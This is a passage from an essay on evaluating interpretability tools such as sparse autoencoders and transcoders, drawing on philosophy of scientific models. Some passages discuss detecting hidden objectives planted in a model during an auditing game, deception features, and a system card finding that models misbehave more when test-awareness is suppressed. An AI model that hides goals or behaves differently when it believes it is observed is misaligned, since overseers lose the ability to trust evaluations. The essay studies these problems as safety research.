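More recent experiments have tested SAEs directly, with mixed results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary datasets and tested them on eight altered versions, some in another language and some with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Probes on SAE features often did worse than probes on the raw activations. As with the deception probes, a good score on familiar data did not reliably predict performance on other data. If SAE features were the network's own basic concepts, they should arguably have transferred better than the raw activations, but a comparison using one SAE can't settle whether they are.

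The problem may lie in how researchers choose features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. Some features worked across several kinds of data, but the standard search method picked others that didn't generalise. Finding the right feature required data from the new domains.

Results for images are similar. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), TopK SAEs reconstructed activations well for unfamiliar images, but the choice of SAE design made little difference to classification. So better reconstruction on new inputs doesn't necessarily make the features more useful on those inputs.

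*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that a feature can stay inactive on unfamiliar images without having generalised well. A "dog" feature that rarely activates on anything would stay inactive on strange new images that contain no dogs, but it would also miss many of the dogs it should detect. In one comparison on familiar images, a classifier that used the original activations had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.998, while the best combinations of features from two SAE designs scored 0.897 and 0.752. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the classifier had more help from labels.

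There is also some evidence of stability. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) altered 1,000 English prompts in several ways and selected features that responded consistently to each kind of change. On new variants, the selected features responded in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random sets of features. The random baseline is high, and the new variants used the same kinds of change, so the result supports a fairly narrow claim about repeatability.

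Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the opposite for surrogates that replace parts of a network at every layer. In five families of language models, input changes that barely affected meaning were enough to alter which features were dominant, and therefore the explanation. These findings are compatible because a feature can respond predictably to most changes and still flip under one an adversary picks.

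To guard against an adversary, researchers need a bound that holds for every input in some region. Ladner and Althoff calculate an upper bound on how far the surrogate can depart from the network anywhere in the region. They use reachability analysis, which tracks the whole set of activations that a region of inputs could produce, and they could lower the bound considerably by taking it into account when training the surrogate. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise extends findings about a single input to a bounded neighbourhood around it.

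These guarantees are stronger than a guarantee about an average, but they apply to a narrower range of inputs. A neighbourhood of one prompt contains small variations on it, and an attacker can write a prompt outside that neighbourhood. Researchers can instead list the prompts they want to cover. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a circuit that closes quotation marks in a network the size of GPT-2, on a declared set of 1,280 prompts. To make verification possible, the researchers had to remove the network's normalisation steps and replace some of its attention heads with short programs, so the proof applies to the altered network.

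## What standards are proposed in place of resemblance?

Philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed three main replacements for resemblance: judging a surrogate by whether it does a particular job, by whether it has the qualities of a good explanation, or by a checklist of ways it might be wrong. The first has been tested in the most experiments, because researchers can try a surrogate on a task and compare it with other tools. In these comparisons, SAEs have often performed worse than the other tools.

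### Adequacy for purpose

Scientists build climate models on simplifications they know to be false, so it makes little sense to ask whether the evidence shows that such a model is true. Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, argued that a climate model's match with past observations confirms at most the model's adequacy for a particular purpose, not the model itself.

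In *Model Evaluation* (2020), Parker gives two definitions of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose on that occasion. It is adequate for a type of use if it would very probably achieve the purpose whenever it was used in that way. For forecasters who want to predict whether a hurricane will raise the sea to a dangerous level in the next 48 hours, one correct forecast is enough for the first kind of adequacy, but they need the second. Likewise, an auditor who discovers one hidden motive using an SAE has shown only that the SAE worked once.

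Adequacy also depends on the user, the method and the circumstances. A model with very accurate equations may explain nothing to a user who can't follow them. A computer model may give bad forecasts because one of its simplifications magnifies common errors in the starting data, although it would do well with better data. The weights in Weisberg's formula also reflect the modeller's aims, but the formula compares only the model and its target. A complete copy of a network's parameters would score at least as well as any other model on that comparison, but it would be useless to someone trying to understand the network.

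The same tool can be adequate for suggesting what to investigate but not for declaring a network safe. Suppose a tool uncovers a hidden motive in one attempt out of eight, which is roughly how often auditors with natural language autoencoders succeeded in Anthropic's test. If the auditors can recognise the right answer when they see it, they have a 93% chance of finding the motive in 20 attempts (assuming that the attempts are independent, which is optimistic). But they learn almost nothing from a single failed attempt, because the tool misses a real motive seven times out of eight.

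The best way to test a model's adequacy is to try it on a sample of its intended uses, but this isn't always possible. For example, scientists shouldn't wait for an accident at a nuclear reactor to find out whether a computer model correctly predicts how radioactive material would spread. They can test the model on other materials in other places, but they then have to consider whether the differences matter. Accurate predictions on flat land are weak evidence that the model would work for a reactor surrounded by hills. Developers have the same problem when they want to know how an AI system would behave with a real opportunity to escape their control.

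Joel Katzav, another philosopher, objected that scientists often can't tell whether a climate model is adequate for long-term predictions. He suggested asking only whether its results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is also a purpose, though an easier one to meet. This reply is sensible and applies well to surrogates. Researchers may have good evidence that an attribution graph is adequate for suggesting a mechanism, but not that it is adequate for establishing one. The danger is that a lab will test a graph for the easier purpose and then describe the results as if it had tested for the harder one.

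Parker also responds to the worry that her view undervalues accurate representation. She says that accurate representation can be the purpose, and that a purpose may require a prediction to be right for roughly the right reasons. This makes her view hard to refute, but it also means the view can't always replace a standard of accuracy, because researchers who want a true description of a network's mechanism still need a way to tell whether they have one.

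### Idealisations and mistakes

Some philosophers go further and argue that falsehoods in a surrogate may not be defects. Cynthia Rudin has warned that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that scientific explanations have never had to be strictly true. Scientists often use idealisations, which are intentional distortions, so the task is to distinguish these from deceptive explanations.

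*Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022), by the philosopher Will Fleisher, makes a similar case for LIME. This method explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to a network's behaviour on similar inputs. Critics object that LIME uses a different algorithm from the network and sometimes makes different predictions, so it only rationalises the network's output. Fleisher thinks it works much like idealised models in science. In a conference talk, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, he adds that whether an idealisation is appropriate depends on the audience and the benefits. LIME leaves out factors that hardly affect the network's output and highlights the ones that matter, which can help people without technical training.

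Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, defends approximating a whole network with a very simple surrogate, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. He argues that such a surrogate can't be similar to the network in the way Giere and Weisberg require, but that it can still help a doctor understand roughly which factors drive a network's predictions about diabetes. On his account, people understand the network to the extent that they can use it and draw conclusions about it. User studies are needed to find out how large a decision tree can become before it stops helping.

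These are good defences of surrogates that describe what a network computes. Páez explicitly sets aside how the network computes it, which is what people usually want a transcoder to show. The comparison with science is also less reassuring for SAEs and transcoders than for LIME. Physicists often treat the molecules of a gas as points that don't attract each other. They know this is false, but they also know that the error matters little at ordinary pressures and roughly when it will start to matter.

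Interpretability has some deliberate idealisations. For example, researchers building a local replacement model copy the attention patterns from the original network, knowing that the resulting graph can't explain those patterns. By contrast, nobody chose the datapoint feature in Olah's toy transcoder, and nobody who saw only the transcoder would know that the feature was a distortion, so it is a mistake even if it happens to do no harm.

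Fleisher's defence also depends on the factual claim that LIME leaves out only factors that hardly affect the output. If it leaves out an important factor, the explanation is misleading, however simple it is. So an idealisation may ignore much of the network, but someone has to find out which parts hardly affect the output.

Interpretability researchers have become more pragmatic. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at interventions for safety-related tasks, from the ambitious search for a complete mechanistic understanding. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was adopting the pragmatic approach.

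Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, would judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it matches the network's "real" structure. They reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition, and draw a comparison with biology, where scientists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating any one level as the right one.

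The comparison supports the claim that several decompositions can be correct, but not the claim that usefulness alone makes them correct. The body can be correctly divided into cells or into organs because both exist. Medieval doctors divided the body's fluids into four humours, and that division would have been wrong even if some of their treatments had worked.

### Do SAEs help with practical tasks?

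*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, reports the largest test of SAEs as inputs to probes. According to *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they trained one probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations and another on the features of an SAE. The SAE features gave no advantage, even when there were few training examples, when some labels were wrong, or when one answer was much more common than the other.

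Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs lose because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. That can't be the whole explanation, because an SAE could put the information in a form that is easier for a probe to use, even though it can't add any. If "basketball player" were a single feature, a probe should be able to find it from a handful of examples. The failure on small datasets is therefore the most disappointing result for anyone who thinks SAEs recover a network's own concepts, although the dictionary may have lacked the right features for many of these tasks.

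Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes restricted to a few SAE features, especially on prompts unlike the training data. The team announced in 2025 that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in 2025, tests both detection and steering. For detection, they used 500 concepts and generated texts with and without each one. At least four simpler methods beat the SAE, including a linear probe and just asking a language model whether the concept was present. For steering, they tried to make a model work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

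$$\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F},$$

which is 1.5 for scores of 2, 1 and 2, and zero if any score is zero. Prompting the model and fine-tuning it both beat steering with SAE features.

Dana Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used features that detect a concept but may have little effect on the output. When they selected features by their effect on the output, steering scores rose by a factor of two to three, which made SAEs competitive with some supervised methods. This is a good defence of SAEs as steering tools but a weaker defence of their labels, since most people would expect a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" to be involved both in recognising the bridge and in talking about it.

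In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models to test whether SAEs with better feature labels are also better at steering. They scored each SAE on how well its labels predicted its features' activity and how well those features steered the model. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two scores was 0.30, so in a random pair of these SAEs, the one with the better labels is also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The correlation was stronger in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared in those with hundreds of active features.

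They then chose features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by 52.5% over Arad and colleagues' method, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. They conclude that interpretability doesn't matter for the features that steer best. But their second analysis appears to compare interpretability with the improvement from choosing better features, not with the final steering score. If so, it shows only that SAEs with good and bad labels gained about equally from the selection.

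Peng and colleagues think these results depend on whether researchers already know which concept they want. In detection and steering they do, and there are many other ways to act on a known concept. SAEs are more useful for listing concepts researchers haven't thought of. In one study, Rajiv Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts such as news headlines, and looked for features that predicted how much attention the headlines received. The features suggested hypotheses, such as that headlines about protests get more or less attention than others.

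In a 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team had access to neither the network's internals nor its training data. The game shows that SAEs can contribute to a successful audit, but not how much difference they made, because the winning teams had so many other advantages.

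Peng and colleagues also count the work of Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku as a success at discovering unknown concepts. Discovering a hypothesis is useful both here and in the headline example, but I think the cases differ importantly because only the Haiku work is meant to end in a description of a network. If researchers use an SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract readers, they can test it by counting readers, whether or not any network has a concept of protests. If they use a transcoder to form the hypothesis that Haiku uses "Texas" as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin", they have to test it on Haiku's internal states.

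### The virtues of a good explanation

Another proposal is to judge surrogates as explanations, since a tool can be useful without explaining anything. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin with networks trained on simple algebra, whose rival explanations seemed valid but contradicted each other. They propose choosing between such explanations by their "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

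Fit with the existing data is only one of these. They also want an explanation to be consistent, simple and falsifiable, to succeed on new data, to connect observations that seemed unrelated, and to draw on general laws. They give most of these virtues a formula. The one they call co-explanation is

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E)=\log\frac{P(x_1,\ldots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)},$$

where $E$ is the explanation and $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ are the observations. It measures how much better the explanation predicts the observations together than it would if they were unrelated.

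Suppose a network refuses half of all borderline requests and always makes the same decision in French as in English. Under explanation A, each language has its own independent refusal mechanism, while under explanation B, the two languages share one. Both explanations give a refusal in English a probability of 1/2, and the same for French. But the probability of refusal in both languages is 1/4 under A and 1/2 under B. After ten requests with matching decisions, the results are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as probable under B as under A. An evaluation that scored each response separately would rate the two explanations equally.

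A defender of A might reply that two mechanisms learned from similar data would tend to agree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a virtue for this situation too, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch. A good explanation is hard to vary, so nobody can easily patch it to fit inconvenient results. They define this as being at a local maximum of fit minus complexity:

$$hv(E)=\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E).$$

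The patch improves A's fit but makes A more complicated, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how people measure the complexity $k$.

Complexity is hard to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. In Olah's toy transcoder example, such measures conflict. The transcoder with the datapoint feature is simpler if simplicity means few active features, but the faithful transcoder is simpler if it means a short dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a clear definition of simplicity as a problem for future research.

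A deeper doubt is whether simple explanations of trained networks are more likely to be true. The transformer that did modular addition with Fourier transforms, for instance, had a much simpler rival explanation that was false. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract. They describe their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" as a conjecture that must hold for mechanistic interpretability to succeed. If a network relied on thousands of unrelated special cases, a simple and unified explanation of it would be wrong.

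The virtues are probably most helpful for choosing between explanations that have already passed intervention tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count success on a practical task as one kind of success on new data, so practical success is some evidence that an explanation is true but doesn't replace the other virtues.

### A checklist for SAE features

A website on the validity of interpretability claims takes a more cautious approach, with a list of 27 criteria drawn from philosophy, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability itself. Its *Case Study* of SAE features applies them to the claim that these features are real units that the network uses. For a feature labelled "deception", the main questions and gaps are as follows:

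| Kind of validity | Question | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is this one definite thing, distinct from sarcasm or fiction? | Researchers rarely test similar concepts |
| Internal | Does changing the feature change deception and nothing else? | Researchers rarely measure side effects |
| External | Does the effect carry over to other prompts and settings? | Evidence covers only a few strong features |
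| Measurement | Would another SAE find the same feature? | Most features agree poorly across runs |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence favour this label over its rivals? | Researchers rarely rule out other labels |

The verdict is "weak" in all five rows. SAE features clearly pass only one of the 27 criteria, which is that researchers say what kind of claim they are making. The case study concludes only that researchers haven't gathered the evidence that would support the features, not that the features are false.

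One of its best points is that the texts used to label a feature can't also count as evidence for that label, because that would be circular. A better test would compare related concepts. Suppressing the "deception" feature should reduce deception but leave sarcasm unchanged, and suppressing a "sarcasm" feature should do the reverse. Without the second half, the test couldn't rule out that suppressing either feature just makes the network write more blandly.

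In the best-known SAE demonstration, Anthropic used a Golden Gate Bridge feature in 2024 to make Claude bring up the bridge constantly. According to the case study, this requires setting the feature to about five times its typical strength. At its typical strength the shift is subtle, and at ten times or more the output becomes repetitive or incoherent. The demonstration therefore shows what the feature can do when amplified, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use.

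The checklist is too strict in places. Under it, a result can't be valid if the instrument doesn't give the same result twice. This is reasonable for a bathroom scale, but two different SAE dictionaries can both be right about particular features if neither is complete. Researchers have also filled some of the gaps. Tian and colleagues, for example, measured how often features fail to activate on what their labels describe.

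A checklist avoids one problem with Weisberg's formula, because a high score in one row can't make up for a blank in another. But people still have to decide which blanks they can tolerate, and that depends on their purpose. Someone using a feature to steer a chatbot needs to know about side effects, while someone using it to rule out deception needs to know how often it misses deception.

### Useful but false

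The main objection to judging surrogates by their usefulness is that a false description can be useful. For over a thousand years, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well with Ptolemy's model, in which the sun and planets circle the earth. In the usual version of the model, Venus always stayed between the earth and the sun, so it could never look nearly full. In 1610, Galileo saw through his telescope that it sometimes did. The model predicted positions adequately but failed to predict a new kind of observation.

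The results on steering show that a method can be useful without describing a network accurately. Prompting beat SAEs on AxBench, though a prompt doesn't describe what happens inside a network. An SAE could also list a network's concepts accurately and still be a clumsy way to steer it. So the negative results are good reasons to choose other tools for detection and steering, but they don't refute the claim that SAE features represent something real.

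Defenders of mechanistic explanation reply that some uses require a true description. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that developers can't test a network on every input, so they need to know how its parts work together to anticipate what it will do in new situations. Their example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict.

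This example supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Researchers needed only one true fact about CLIP's mechanism, not an account of the whole network. They could have found the weakness without looking inside if they had thought to try labels. But the neurons gave them a reason to try labels, and a false description would probably have led them to test the wrong inputs. Parker's view is also closest to the demand for truth here, because when people can't test a model directly in the situation they care about, they have to rely partly on what they know about how it works.

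AI developers use surrogates in both ways. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used natural language autoencoders to suggest hypotheses that they could check by other means. A false suggestion would have wasted their time but not necessarily misled them.

Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 relies more heavily on the meaning of internal states. Researchers suppressed representations that seemed related to recognising a test, in order to estimate how the model would behave if it didn't suspect it was being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This result supports such an estimate only if the suppressed representations stand for that suspicion. If they stand for something broader, such as a sense that a request is dubious, suppressing them could make the model behave worse for a different reason, and the estimate would be wrong. Suppressing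 random directions for comparison can rule out general damage to the model as the cause, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.
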